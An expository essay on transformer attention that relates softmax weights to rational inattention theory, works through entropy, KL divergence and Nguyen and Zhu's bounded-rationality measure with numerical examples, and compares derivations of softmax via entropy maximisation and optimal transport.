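# Transformer attention as an optimal choice under limited information processing

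## How attention weights are computed, and the measures of information used to interpret them

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most large language models, which write text by predicting it piece by piece. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. Transformers contain attention heads, which give each available piece of text a weight between 0 and 1 and then mix information from those pieces in proportion to the weights. The weights are computed with a formula called softmax. The same formula appears in the economic theory of rational inattention, where it describes the best choices of an agent who can process only limited information. In *Divergence-based Safety Measure for Large Language Models via Rational Inattention*, Nguyen and Zhu (2026) treat the shared formula as a link between attention and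 human decision-making under limited capacity. Others derive softmax from general principles that don't involve a decision-maker, and a sceptic can object that the shared formula explains little.

### One attention head

A language model works on tokens, usually short words or fragments of longer ones. It has a learned vector (a list of numbers) for every token in its vocabulary. In the classic design, it adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) explains that the model would otherwise treat a text as an unordered bag of words.

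Write x₁, …, xₜ for the vectors of the tokens so far, with xₜ the latest. A head has three matrices, W_q, W_k and W_v, whose entries were settled in training. The calculation for the latest token then runs like this:

1. Multiply xₜ by W_q to get a query vector, q. Multiply each available token's vector xᵢ by W_k to get its key vector, kᵢ, and by W_v to get its value vector, vᵢ.
2. Take the dot product of the query with each key. The result, sᵢ = q·kᵢ, is the attention score of token i.
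3. Divide every score by √dₖ, where dₖ is the number of entries in a key vector.
4. Apply softmax: exponentiate each scaled score and divide by the sum of all the exponentials. This gives the attention weights, wᵢ = exp(sᵢ/√dₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/√dₖ), which are positive and add to 1.
5. Average the value vectors using those weights. The head's result is Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ.

The monograph *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the query as what a position seeks, the key as what another position offers, and the value as the information itself. These are figures of speech, since the head only multiplies matrices that training has adjusted to improve the model's predictions.

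In a text generator the available tokens are the latest one and everything before it. The model sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, and softmax turns those into weights of exactly zero. (Nguyen and Zhu write the sum over strictly earlier tokens only. The formula is otherwise the same.)

Step 3, the division by √dₖ, is important for what follows. Vaswani and colleagues noted that if the entries of q and k are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance dₖ. Their heads used dₖ = 64, so typical scores would have a spread of about 8, and dividing by √64 = 8 brings the spread back to 1. They suspected that without this division, softmax would end up in regions where its gradient, which training relies on, is tiny.

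Three tokens with scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0 have exponentials of 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107, so their weights are about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. With dₖ = 64, the unscaled scores would be 16, 8 and 0, and softmax would put about 0.9997 of the weight on the first token. The derivative of a weight with respect to its own score is w(1 − w). For the first token, this is about 0.22 with scaling and 0.0003 without it, so the worry that large scores make gradients too small was reasonable.

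Softmax weights depend only on the differences between scores, so scaled scores of 102, 101 and 100 would give the same weights as in the example. Raising one token's scaled score by 1 multiplies its weight relative to each of the others by e, about 2.72, however many other tokens there are.

Because the weights must add to 1, a head must assign all of its weight even when no token is useful. Much of it often goes to an attention sink, a token (typically the first in the text) that receives large weights regardless of its content. Some recent open models address this by adding a learned number to the denominator of softmax. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) uses this method and gives the formula. The extra term acts like an imaginary token with a value vector of zero. If its score is 0, the three weights in the example shrink to about 0.610, 0.225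 and 0.083, and the remaining 0.083 goes to the imaginary token, which adds nothing to the output.

### From heads to a predicted token

The original transformer ran eight heads in parallel in each attention layer, each with its own query, key and value matrices, then joined their results and multiplied them by an output matrix. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that this is equivalent to each head separately adding its own contribution to a running total, called the residual stream. The paper also distinguishes a head's queries and keys, which determine which tokens contribute, from its value and output matrices, which determine what those tokens contribute.

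After the attention layer, a feed-forward network processes each position separately and adds its result to the same total. The model stacks many of these pairs of layers (96 in GPT-3). Finally, it multiplies the latest token's vector by an "unembedding" matrix to get one number for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns those numbers into probabilities for the next token.

Softmax appears in two places. Inside a head, it spreads weight over tokens already in the text, and the head uses these weights to average over the tokens rather than selecting one. At the output, it spreads probability over tokens that might come next, and the model draws a token from those probabilities.

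*The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) compared eleven high-performing open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) as of September 2026. Although designs have changed since 2017, all eleven kept some explicit way to retrieve individual tokens. Many restrict it to selected tokens or combine it with other kinds of layers.

### Entropy and temperature

Since attention weights are positive and add to 1, the mathematics of probability applies to them, including the measures of information that go back to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s. The basic one is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is:

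H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2 and in nats when it is natural (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Pinkard and Waller (2022), in *A visual introduction to information theory*, explain entropy with marbles drawn from an urn. If four colours are equally likely, a binary record of the draws needs 2 digits per marble. If the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, a code that gives shorter strings to more common colours needs only 1.75 digits per marble on average, and no code does better. These averages, 2 and 1.75, are the entropies of the two distributions in bits. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and reaches its maximum, log n, when all n outcomes are equally likely.

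For the three-token example, the terms are 0.271, 0.344 and 0.217, so the entropy is about 0.83 nats, against a maximum of log 3, or 1.10. The maximum grows with the number of tokens, which makes raw entropies harder to compare between long and short texts. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) therefore uses a normalised entropy that runs from 0 (all weight on one token) to 1 (equal weights). The example's normalised entropy is about 0.76.

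Entropy does not depend on which token gets which weight, so swapping the first and third weights in the example leaves it at 0.83. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026), which measured entropy for each head, warns that low entropy does not identify the attended content or imply better performance.

The number that divides the scores before softmax goes by the name of temperature, usually written τ. In the standard head τ = √dₖ. Halving or doubling it changes the example as follows:

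| Temperature | Scaled scores | Attention weights | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 4, 2, 0 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | 0.44 |
| Original | 2, 1, 0 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.83 |
| Doubled | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.506, 0.307, 0.186 | 1.02 |

The temperature changes how much the top token dominates, but not the ranking of the tokens. As the temperature falls towards zero, all the weight moves to the token with the highest score. As it rises without limit, the three weights each approach one third.

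Although √dₖ is a constant that the designers chose, the effective temperature also depends on the length of the query vector. A dot product equals the length of the query times the length of the key times the cosine of the angle between them. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (Tao, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) points out that doubling the length of a query therefore doubles all of its scores, which has the same effect as halving the temperature. Training can thus sharpen or flatten the weights separately for each token. The length of a key scales one token's score for every query compared with it.

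Models do seem to use this freedom, at least on the key side. When Tao and colleagues shuffled key lengths between texts in a standard model with 190 million parameters, its prediction loss rose by 0.188. Many current models, including OLMo 3 and Qwen 3, use QK-Norm, which normalises queries and keys to stop scores from growing too large in training. This removes most of the information that the lengths carried, and in a model with QK-Norm the same shuffle raised the loss by only 0.00012. Anyone who interprets the temperature as a penalty per unit of information has to specify whether that penalty is √dₖ or an effective temperature that varies from query to query, and the answer may depend on the model.

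### KL divergence and mutual information

Entropy describes a single distribution. To compare two, P and Q, information theory uses the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, which Witten (2018), in *A Mini-Introduction To Information Theory*, introduces as a measure of how quickly observations would expose a wrong theory. If the theory predicts Q and the truth is P, the divergence is

D(P‖Q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

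KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. It is also asymmetric. The divergence of the example's weights from equal weights of a third each is about 0.27 nats, while the divergence in the other direction is about 0.31. The 0.27 is also the difference between the maximum entropy, 1.10, and the actual entropy, 0.83. The divergence from equal weights equals this difference for any set of weights, so rewarding high entropy amounts to penalizing KL divergence from equal weights.

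Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = Σₓ Σᵧ p(x,y) log[ p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y)) ]

Witten notes that mutual information is a KL divergence between the joint distribution of X and Y and the distribution they would have if they were independent. Pinkard and Waller illustrate mutual information with a black-and-white photograph of a coloured object, which shows the object's shape but not its colour. The photograph carries no information about colour if shape and colour are independent, but it carries the full 2 bits if there are four equally likely colours and each shape comes in only one of them.

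Mutual information can also be applied to attention if there is more than one situation. Suppose situations A and B are equally likely. The weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 in A, and the first and third are swapped in B. If the weights are treated as probabilities of picking each token, someone who doesn't know the situation can only use their averages, about 0.378, 0.245 and 0.378, which have an entropy of 1.08 nats. Learning the situation lowers the entropy to 0.83 nats, so the mutual information between situation and token is about 0.25 nats. If the weights were the same in both situations, the mutual information would be zero, although the entropy in each would still be 0.83 nats.

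Entropy is calculated from a single set of attention weights, whereas mutual information depends on how the weights vary across situations and how often each situation occurs. Rational inattention models usually base the penalty for processing information on mutual information.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

Nobody seriously disputes that the softmax formula solves an optimisation problem. Litman (2025) proved in *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* that attention weights uniquely maximise the average score plus τ times the entropy of the weights. In the example, using scaled scores, for which τ is 1, the softmax weights achieve 1.58 + 0.83 = 2.41. Putting all the weight on the top token achieves 2.00, and equal weights achieve 2.10.

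It is much less clear whether a trained model faces that problem. The proof takes the scores as given and assumes that higher scores are better. But training adjusts the matrices that produce the scores to predict text, so separate arguments are needed to show that a dot product measures the benefit of attending to a token and that concentrating the weights has a drawback for the model. Evidence about either claim has to come from how models train and what their heads do afterwards, because the softmax formula is the same whether or not the claims are true.

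Researchers have also debated, without reference to economics, whether attention weights explain a model's output. A head can put 0.665 of its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero, so that the token contributes almost nothing to the result. Other heads may cancel that contribution, and the feed-forward layers change the total again before the model makes a prediction. Whether the weights optimally balance score against entropy does not determine how well they explain why the model produced a particular word.

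## The case that attention is rationally inattentive

Suppose an agent loses a fixed amount of payoff for each nat of information it acquires. Economists have proved that it should choose among options with softmax probabilities, provided that the options look alike before it learns anything. Nguyen and Zhu apply this theorem to transformers by treating the tokens as the options, the attention scores as the payoffs, and the temperature as the payoff lost per nat. How well this interpretation holds up depends largely on how well transformers meet the theorem's precise conditions.

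### Limited capacity

Christopher Sims, a Princeton economist, developed the theory to explain why people and firms respond slowly and erratically to economic news. *Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003) models an agent whose actions depend on its observations only through a communication channel of finite capacity. A channel's capacity, which internet providers advertise in bits per second, is the most mutual information its output can carry about its input.

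Rational inattention theory is about information that is already within reach. Sims (2005), in *Rational inattention*, pointed out that most people could easily find far more relevant information than they ever act on, and that the difficulty is turning it into decisions. He separated this from costly investigation. The head of a drug company might approve a clinical trial, approve a focus group on packaging, or step outside to see if it's raining. If each has two equally likely answers, each yields exactly one bit, so counting bits doesn't help in choosing among them. A transformer seems a reasonable candidate for the theory in this respect, since an attention head in the classic design has every earlier token available to it.

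Limited capacity adds noise to an agent's decisions, but the agent also chooses what to be vague about. Sims analyzed a saver who splits an uncertain amount of wealth between spending now and later. A saver who knew the amount would spend half of it now, but one with limited capacity has to choose how closely spending should track wealth and where the errors should fall. As capacity grows, the best plan moves closer to spending half.

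### State, signal and action

Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, worked out what Sims's idea implies for an agent who picks one option from a finite list. The state of the world is the list of true payoffs, v = (v₁, …, v_N). The agent doesn't know the state, but does know how likely each possible state is. The choice has two stages:

1. The agent picks an information strategy, which sets the probability of receiving each signal in each state. More informative strategies cost more.
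2. The agent receives a signal, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and takes the option with the highest expected payoff.

The cost in stage 1 is the mutual information between signal and state, multiplied by λ, the cost per nat. Matějka and McKay motivate this by imagining an agent who learns by asking yes-or-no questions that each have the same cost, so the total cost is proportional to the expected number of questions.

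The agent can seek any kind of information. It can study one option in detail and ignore the rest, or find out which of two options is better without learning how good either is. The review *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) treats this freedom as the main difference from other theories of costly information, which typically allow only one form of information.

Matějka and McKay's *Supplementary material* (2014) solves a case with two options, one of which has a known payoff. Suppose a traveller can take a train, which is worth 0.4 for sure, or a bus, which is worth 1 if it is fast and 0 if it is slow. Both speeds are equally likely, and each nat of information the traveller acquires subtracts 0.5 from the payoff. A traveller who learns nothing should take the bus, for an expected payoff of 0.5. One who learns the bus's speed exactly expects 0.7, or 0.35 after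 subtracting 0.35 for the information. The best strategy is to learn a little, which gives an expected payoff of 0.564, or 0.519 after subtracting 0.045 for the information.

### From signals to choice probabilities

The problem looks hard in this form because the agent can choose any set of signals. Matějka and McKay simplified it by showing that the best strategy needs at most one signal for each option. Suppose two different signals would both lead the traveller to take the bus. Merging them would leave every choice the same and reduce the information the traveller has to process, since entropy is strictly concave. Each remaining signal therefore amounts to a recommendation. In the example, the traveller thinks the bus is fast with probability 0.64 after a "bus" signal and 0.19 after a "train" signal.

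Once signals and options match one to one, the signals can drop out of the problem. The agent only has to choose Pᵢ(v), the probability of taking option i in state v, so as to maximise

E[Σᵢ vᵢPᵢ(v)] − λ E[Σᵢ Pᵢ(v) log(Pᵢ(v)/P⁰ᵢ)]

Here E is the average over states. The default weight P⁰ᵢ is the average of Pᵢ(v) over states, which is the probability of choosing option i before learning anything about the state. The second term is λ times the mutual information between the option and the state. This mutual information equals the KL divergence of the agent's choice probabilities from its default weights, averaged over states.

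The solution follows from balancing gains and costs within one state. Raising Pᵢ(v) slightly adds vᵢ to the payoff, and adds λ log(Pᵢ(v)/P⁰ᵢ) to the cost of information, per unit of probability. The difference between these must be the same for every option the agent uses. If it weren't, the agent could do better by moving some probability from one option to another. So vᵢ − λ log(Pᵢ(v)/P⁰ᵢ) equals some number that doesn't depend on i. Solving for Pᵢ(v), and requiring the probabilities to add to 1, gives Matějka and McKay's Theorem 1:

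Pᵢ(v) = P⁰ᵢ exp(vᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ P⁰ⱼ exp(vⱼ/λ)

This is softmax with the payoffs as scores and the price of information as the temperature, except that each exponential is multiplied by a default weight. The traveller's default weights are 0.69 for the bus and 0.31 for the train. The traveller therefore takes the bus with probability 0.88 when it is fast and 0.50 when it is slow. Plain softmax on the same payoffs would give 0.77 and 0.31.

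Default weights work like a constant bonus of λ log P⁰ᵢ added to each option's payoff. The traveller acts as if the bus were worth 0.41 more, relative to the train, than it really is. Maćkowiak and colleagues call these bonuses biases and illustrate them with an employer deciding whether to hire an applicant. If applicants from some group are better on average than the employer's minimum standard, the employer leans towards hiring before reading anything. In their example, an average advantage of 0.2 produces a bias of about 0.1, and an advantage of 0.35 produces a bias of 0.5. At about 0.4, the employer stops reading applications from the group and hires everyone in it.

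### How the agent sets its default weights

Theorem 1 is not yet a complete solution, because the default weights on the right are averages of the probabilities on the left. Matějka and McKay substituted the formula back into the agent's problem and found that the best default weights maximise

E[λ log Σᵢ P⁰ᵢ exp(vᵢ/λ)]

The default weights depend on the prior and the price of information but not on which state has occurred, so the agent can settle them before any signal arrives. For every option with a positive default weight, the average over states of

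exp(vᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ P⁰ⱼ exp(vⱼ/λ)

must equal 1. That condition doesn't reveal which options should have positive weights in the first place. "Always take the train" satisfies both it and Theorem 1, and is a bad plan in the example. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2016), in *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets and Stochastic Choice*, supplied the missing half: for options with a default weight of zero, the same average must be no greater than 1. Any strategy that meets all of these conditions is optimal.

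The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, an older method from information theory, finds the default weights in practice. It starts with a guess, computes the choice probabilities from Theorem 1, averages them over states to get new default weights, and repeats. Each round multiplies an option's default weight by the average above, so the weight grows when that average exceeds 1 and shrinks when it is below 1.

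Many options can have a default weight of exactly zero, so the agent never takes them, whatever the state. The traveller would take the bus without checking anything if the train were worth less than about 0.28, and would always take the train if it were worth more than about 0.72. Caplin and colleagues solved a larger case in which exactly one option is good. Suppose four options have chances of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of being the good one, which is worth 1 while the others are worth 0. With λ = 1, their formula gives default weights of 0.77, 0.23, 0 and 0. The agent never takes the last two options, even though there is a 20% chance that one of them is the good one. Halving λ gives the third option a positive weight, and the weights become about 0.62, 0.31, 0.08 and 0.

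There is usually no formula for the default weights. Engh (2026), in *A Comment on Rational Inattention with Arbitrary Choice Sets*, splits the problem into an inner part, which finds the best choice probabilities for given default weights, and an outer part, which picks the default weights. The inner part always has exactly one solution, and all the difficulty is in the outer part.

### When the answer is plain softmax

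The default weights cancel from Theorem 1 if they are all equal. Matějka and McKay proved that this happens when the options are exchangeable, meaning that relabelling them in any way leaves the agent's prior unchanged, and when their payoffs can differ. The proof is short. The problem has a single solution in this case. If that solution gave one option a larger default weight than another, swapping the two labels would produce a different solution that was just as good, which is a contradiction. So each default weight is 1/N, and the choice probabilities are

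Pᵢ(v) = exp(vᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ/λ)

The three-token example from the previous section fits this result if we treat its scaled scores as payoffs. Suppose an agent faces three options worth 2, 1 and 0, with all six orderings equally likely and λ = 1. The default weights are then one third each. When the options are worth 2, 1 and 0 in that order, the agent chooses them with probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The expected payoff is 1.58 and the information cost is 0.27, which leaves 1.31, compared with 1 for an agent who picks blindly.

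Exchangeability is a strong condition on the prior, but it allows the payoffs to be correlated and to have any range. The formula for the choice probabilities is the same for every such prior, because the agent adjusts what it learns to suit it.

If the options don't look alike in advance, the same payoffs can lead to different choices. With default weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, payoffs of 2, 1 and 0 would give choice probabilities of 0.34, 0.38 and 0.28, so the agent would choose the second-best option most often. Because of the default weights, the odds between two options can also change when the agent's prior or the list of options changes, which violates Luce's axiom.

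#### Ties between solutions

Theorem 1 describes every solution to the agent's problem, but there can be more than one. For example, an agent with λ = 1 might face two equally likely states and three options. The first option yields 0 in one state and 1.10 (the logarithm of 3) in the other, the second yields the same amounts with the states swapped, and the third always yields 0.69 (the logarithm of 2). The agent can take the third option without learning anything, or it can acquire 0.13 nats of information and pick the better of the first two options three times out of four. The second plan has an expected payoff of 0.82, which is also 0.69 after subtracting the 0.13 for information. The two plans are therefore equally good, and so is any mixture of them.

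Matějka and McKay's supplementary material gives the condition that rules out such ties. The solution is unique if no option's exponentiated payoff, exp(vᵢ/λ), equals a weighted sum of the others' in every state, with weights adding to 1. The example violates this condition because the options' exponentiated payoffs in the two states are (1, 3), (3, 1) and (2, 2), and the third pair is the average of the other two. Duplicate options also violate it. Whenever there are ties, the agent could drop at least one option and do no worse.

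For a finite list of options, Matějka and McKay's view seems closer to the truth than Engh's description of the best default weights as generically non-unique, because ties occur only when payoffs line up exactly. If the sure option in the example paid 0.70, it would be the only best choice, and if it paid 0.68, the agent would never take it.

### A price or a limit

So far the agent could acquire as much information as it liked, at a cost per nat. Sims's original agent instead had a fixed capacity, so it could acquire information without cost up to a limit but no more than that. Michael Woodford notes in *Random Discrete Adjustment* (2017) that the theory adds a single parameter, which can be either the limit on information flow or the cost per unit.

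A shadow price, the agent's marginal payoff from extra capacity, connects the two versions. When an agent maximises its expected payoff subject to a limit on mutual information, the shadow price replaces λ in the solution. Matějka and McKay point out that Theorem 1 therefore also holds for a fixed capacity. In the three-option example, an agent limited to 0.27 nats would choose with probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, just like the agent with λ = 1.

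They give different results when the problem changes. If the payoffs double to 4, 2 and 0, the agent who pays 1 per nat has more at stake, so it buys 0.66 nats instead of 0.27 and takes the best option with probability 0.867. The agent with a fixed capacity already uses all of it, so its probabilities stay at 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, while its shadow price doubles to 2.

A standard attention head behaves like the agent that trades payoff against information at a fixed rate. It always divides its scores by √dₖ, so its weights become more concentrated when the scores double. The weights must add to 1, but this doesn't limit information in Sims's sense, because they can still carry anywhere from zero to log n nats about the state, where n is the number of tokens.

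### How much depends on the cost function

Matějka and McKay state that their results depend on measuring information by mutual information, and other information costs lead to other choice rules. In *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020) showed that, for a given prior, a suitable information cost can produce the choice probabilities of any model in a large family used in economics, including softmax. Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto (2025), in *Modeling information acquisition*, have since derived the conditions for an optimal choice under a much broader class of costs. An application to attention therefore needs a cost with one particular mathematical form, not just any cost that is lower for spread-out weights than for concentrated ones.

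Maćkowiak and colleagues say mutual information is convenient, produces sensible qualitative behaviour and has foundations in coding theory. If someone encodes messages as efficiently as possible, mutual information is proportional to the expected number of symbols the receiver has to process. But the researchers regard it as a benchmark rather than a law, and some experiments on perception go against it. People find it much harder to tell 49 balls from 51 than 10 from 90, although both distinctions require the same mutual information.

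They also address how an agent with limited capacity could solve such a difficult problem. In their view, the theory describes agents who behave *as if* they had solved it. The agent may have found the strategy through experience or evolution, and the theory should work best for decisions that recur many times. It would therefore apply to an attention head, without any deliberation by the head, if training over a very large number of predictions had pushed the head's weights towards those that a rationally inattentive agent would choose.

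### Attention weights as a solution

Nguyen and Zhu start from the model of state, signal and action, reduce it to choice probabilities in the same way, and derive the formula in Theorem 1. They note that attention weights have the same functional form. They suggest this might explain reports that language models show human-like bounded rationality, which means making decisions that are sensible given limited capacity but not ideal.

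Their formal claim is the result that Litman had proved in 2025, that a head's attention weights uniquely maximise

Σᵢ wᵢsᵢ + τH(w)

where sᵢ are the attention scores and τ = √dₖ. The reason is that, for any weights w, this quantity equals

τ log Σᵢ exp(sᵢ/τ) − τD(w‖w*)

where w* are the softmax weights and D is the KL divergence. The first part doesn't depend on w. The second is a penalty that disappears only when w = w*. So softmax gives the best possible value, no other weights match it, and the optimal value is

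V(τ) = τ log Σᵢ exp(sᵢ/τ)

Nguyen and Zhu call this the τ-bounded rationality value. For the three tokens with dₖ = 64, the temperature is 8 and the scores before scaling are 16, 8 and 0, so V is 8 × 2.408, or 19.26.

They also state that the rational inattention problem itself has a unique solution. This claim is stronger than Matějka and McKay's theorem, and the tie between studying and taking a sure payoff is a counterexample. The mistake doesn't affect the head's problem, which has a unique solution because entropy is strictly concave and there are no default weights to choose.

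How close is the head's problem to the economic one? In Matějka and McKay's model, the cost of information in one state is λ times the KL divergence from the default weights. If those are equal, the divergence is log n − H, so an agent with exchangeable options maximises, in each state,

Σᵢ vᵢPᵢ + λH(P) − λ log n

The last term is a constant, so it can be dropped. Replacing payoffs with attention scores and λ with τ then gives exactly the problem that Nguyen and Zhu give for a head. This is stronger evidence for the correspondence than a resemblance between two formulas. But the correspondence now requires the tokens to look alike in advance, as well as requiring attention scores to measure the benefit of attending.

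### The bounded-rationality measure

Nguyen and Zhu use the correspondence to construct a number that anyone with access to a model can compute for each head. If the temperature were zero, the head would put all its weight on the token with the highest score, and the value of its problem would be that score. They call this the full rationality value. The bounded-rationality measure is the gap between the two values:

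ΔV(τ) = τ log Σᵢ exp(sᵢ/τ) − maxᵢ sᵢ

For the three tokens, ΔV is 19.26 − 16 = 3.26. Nguyen and Zhu prove that the measure has four properties whenever there are at least two tokens:

- It approaches zero as the temperature approaches zero.
- It is positive at every positive temperature.
- It strictly increases with the temperature. (Its rate of increase turns out to be the entropy of the attention weights.)
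- It never exceeds τ log n. It reaches this limit when all the scores are equal.

The measure has a simpler form. The largest attention weight belongs to the token with the highest score, so

w_max = exp(s_max/τ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ/τ)

Taking logarithms and multiplying by −τ gives

−τ log w_max = τ log Σᵢ exp(sᵢ/τ) − s_max = ΔV(τ)

The bounded-rationality measure is therefore minus the temperature times the logarithm of the largest attention weight. In the example, −8 × log 0.665 is 3.26, as before. The table shows the effect of changing the temperature while the scores stay at 16, 8 and 0.

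| Temperature | Largest attention weight | Bounded-rationality measure | Upper limit, τ log 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.867 | 0.57 | 4.39 |
| 8 | 0.665 | 3.26 | 8.79 |
| 16 | 0.506 | 10.88 | 17.58 |

At a given temperature, then, the measure gives the same information as the top token's attention weight. Two heads that each give their top token a weight of 0.665 have the same value, even if one puts the remaining weight on a single token and the other spreads it over a thousand. A head that puts nearly all its weight on an attention sink has a value close to zero. The measure's upper limit grows with text length, from 8.79 for three tokens to 55.3 for a thousand, so a value that is high for a short prompt may be low for a long one.

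Nguyen and Zhu interpret values near zero as a sign of nearly full rationality, because they think each head should concentrate on one part of the text, much as each expert in a cross-disciplinary team works on one part of a project. They imagine people who rely on a language model checking the measure for every response before making a decision. They add that the link between concentrated attention and the quality of reasoning needs more empirical study.

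The economic theory gives some reason to doubt this interpretation. If all three scores are equal, the measure is at its upper limit, which would put the head as far as possible from full rationality. But a rationally inattentive agent who faces three equal payoffs loses nothing by picking at random and has no reason to acquire information about them. When the agent's options are exchangeable, a natural measure of the loss from limited attention is the highest payoff minus what the agent gets after information costs. In the three-token example, the agent is left with 19.26 − 8.79 = 10.47, which is 5.53 short of 16. This shortfall always equals τ log n − ΔV, so at a fixed temperature and number of tokens, it gets smaller as the bounded-rationality measure gets larger.

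Both the shortfall and the measure go to zero as the temperature does, which is probably why the interpretation looks natural. But the temperature is constant in a standard transformer, so when the measure differs between two heads of the same model, or between two prompts of the same length, the cause is a difference in their scores. In that case the measure and the shortfall move in opposite directions, so it seems safer to treat the measure as an indicator of how concentrated a head's weights are.

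### The experiment on two small models

Nguyen and Zhu applied the measure to OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and the open model GPT-Neo-125M (2021). Both models have 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 in total, and a dₖ of 64, so the temperature is 8 throughout. They compared how far manipulated inputs could shift each model's predictions with how much the bounded-rationality measure changed in the process, and found different patterns in the two models.

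This comparison didn't test whether the heads are rationally inattentive. The measure can be calculated for any softmax head, and even an untrained head with random matrices would satisfy the optimality result exactly. Testing the theory would require comparing the scores a head assigns with an independent estimate of how much it gains by attending to each token.

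## The case that softmax is optimal without any decision-maker

Even an untrained head satisfies the optimality result, so assuming an agent with limited capacity may add nothing to it. Softmax was a standard formula in statistical physics before economists used it to describe choices, and mathematicians can derive it without mentioning payoffs or information costs. Some derivations start from an optimisation problem that trades scores against entropy, and others start from a rule about the odds between two options.

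### A short proof

The previous section stated the identity behind the optimality result, and deriving it takes only one substitution. Write Z = Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ) for softmax's denominator. Taking the logarithm of a softmax weight w*ᵢ and rearranging gives

sᵢ = τ log w*ᵢ + τ log Z

Now take any weights w, and let the cost of attending to a token be minus its score. The expected cost minus the temperature times the entropy is

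−Σᵢ wᵢsᵢ + τ Σᵢ wᵢ log wᵢ

Substituting the first equation into the second turns this into

τ Σᵢ wᵢ log(wᵢ/w*ᵢ) − τ log Z = τD(w‖w*) − τ log Z

Only the KL divergence depends on w, so softmax is the only minimiser. Alpay and Kilictas (2026) give almost the same proof in *Latent Object Permanence*.

The KL term is also the gap between the objective value of any other weights and the optimum. In the example with scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, the gap for equal weights is 0.31.

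The same result can also be read as showing that softmax gives the most spread-out weights that achieve a fixed average score. For example, the softmax weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 have an average scaled score of 1.58 and an entropy of 0.83 nats. Weights of about 0.79, 0 and 0.21 have the same average but an entropy of only 0.52 nats. *You Need Better Attention Priors* (Litman and Guo, 2026) describes standard attention as the least committal distribution that matches a given expected score. On this reading, maximising entropy is a way of favouring a token only as far as the scores require, rather than a way of reducing the amount of information processed.

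That policy is attractive, but it doesn't explain why the average should be 1.58 rather than 1.2 or 1.9. The temperature determines the average, and the proof holds for every positive temperature. Litman calls the usual choice of √dₖ a principled heuristic, which seems fair because the choice doesn't follow from the optimisation problem.

### Attention as a transport problem

Litman's version of the result uses optimal transport, the mathematics of moving goods at the lowest cost. In the classical problem, each bakery has a fixed amount of bread, each café needs a fixed amount, and every route has a cost per loaf. The cheapest plan usually leaves most routes unused. Entropic optimal transport adds a reward for spreading deliveries across routes, so the best plan is unique and uses every route.

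In attention, each query is a bakery with one unit of weight to send out, the keys are the cafés, and the cost of a route is minus the attention score. Unlike in the classical problem, nothing fixes how much weight each key receives, so Litman calls the problem one-sided. Without that constraint, the problem splits into a separate one for each query, and the solutions are the rows of the ordinary attention matrix. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Contextual Relations* (2026) contains a more general proof that also covers infinite sets of queries and keys.

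Some attention mechanisms fix the total weight each query gives and also require every key to receive the same total. Suppose there are two keys and two queries, and the first query gives the keys scaled scores of 2 and 0, while the second gives them 1 and 0. Under softmax, the second query puts 0.73 of its weight on the first key. If each key must receive a total weight of one, the second query puts only 0.38 there, because the first query scores that key higher.

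The one-sided problem therefore describes real attention better. It allows attention sinks, where many queries send most of their weight to one token. It also works in text generators, where a query can't attend to later tokens. Under the two-sided problem, every token in a text generator would have to attend only to itself. The first token has no other option, and it uses up all the weight its key may receive. The second token is then left with only itself, and so on through the text.

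For a single query, the transport view adds very little to the short proof, because the problem reduces to the one above. Its main benefit is making the assumptions visible. Someone who wants attention to behave differently can change the transport costs, the constraints or the reward for spreading, and then work out which weights are optimal.

### Attention with a prior

One such change replaces the entropy reward with a penalty for departing from a chosen prior distribution π over the tokens. The problem is then to minimise

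−Σᵢ wᵢsᵢ + τD(w‖π)

and Litman proved that the unique solution is

wᵢ = πᵢ exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ πⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)

Standard attention is the case where π is uniform. The general formula matches the one in Matějka and McKay's Theorem 1, with the prior in place of the default weights. But Litman's prior can be any positive distribution, while a rationally inattentive agent's default weights must equal its average choice probabilities. A head with a prior would therefore be rationally inattentive only if the prior equaled its average attention weights.

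Some existing attention designs implicitly use a prior. ALiBi (Attention with Linear Biases) subtracts a penalty from each score in proportion to the token's distance from the query. Litman showed that the resulting attention weights solve the optimization problem with a prior that decays exponentially with distance. If the penalty is 0.5 per position after scaling, each step back in the text multiplies a token's prior weight by about 0.61.

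Litman and Guo went further by learning the prior during training. Their mechanism, GOAT, learns one component that depends on the distance between query and key and another that depends only on the key's position. It reserves a few entries of the query and key vectors for these components, so the usual attention software can run it unchanged. They report that it outperformed their baselines on long-context retrieval, computer vision and computational biology.

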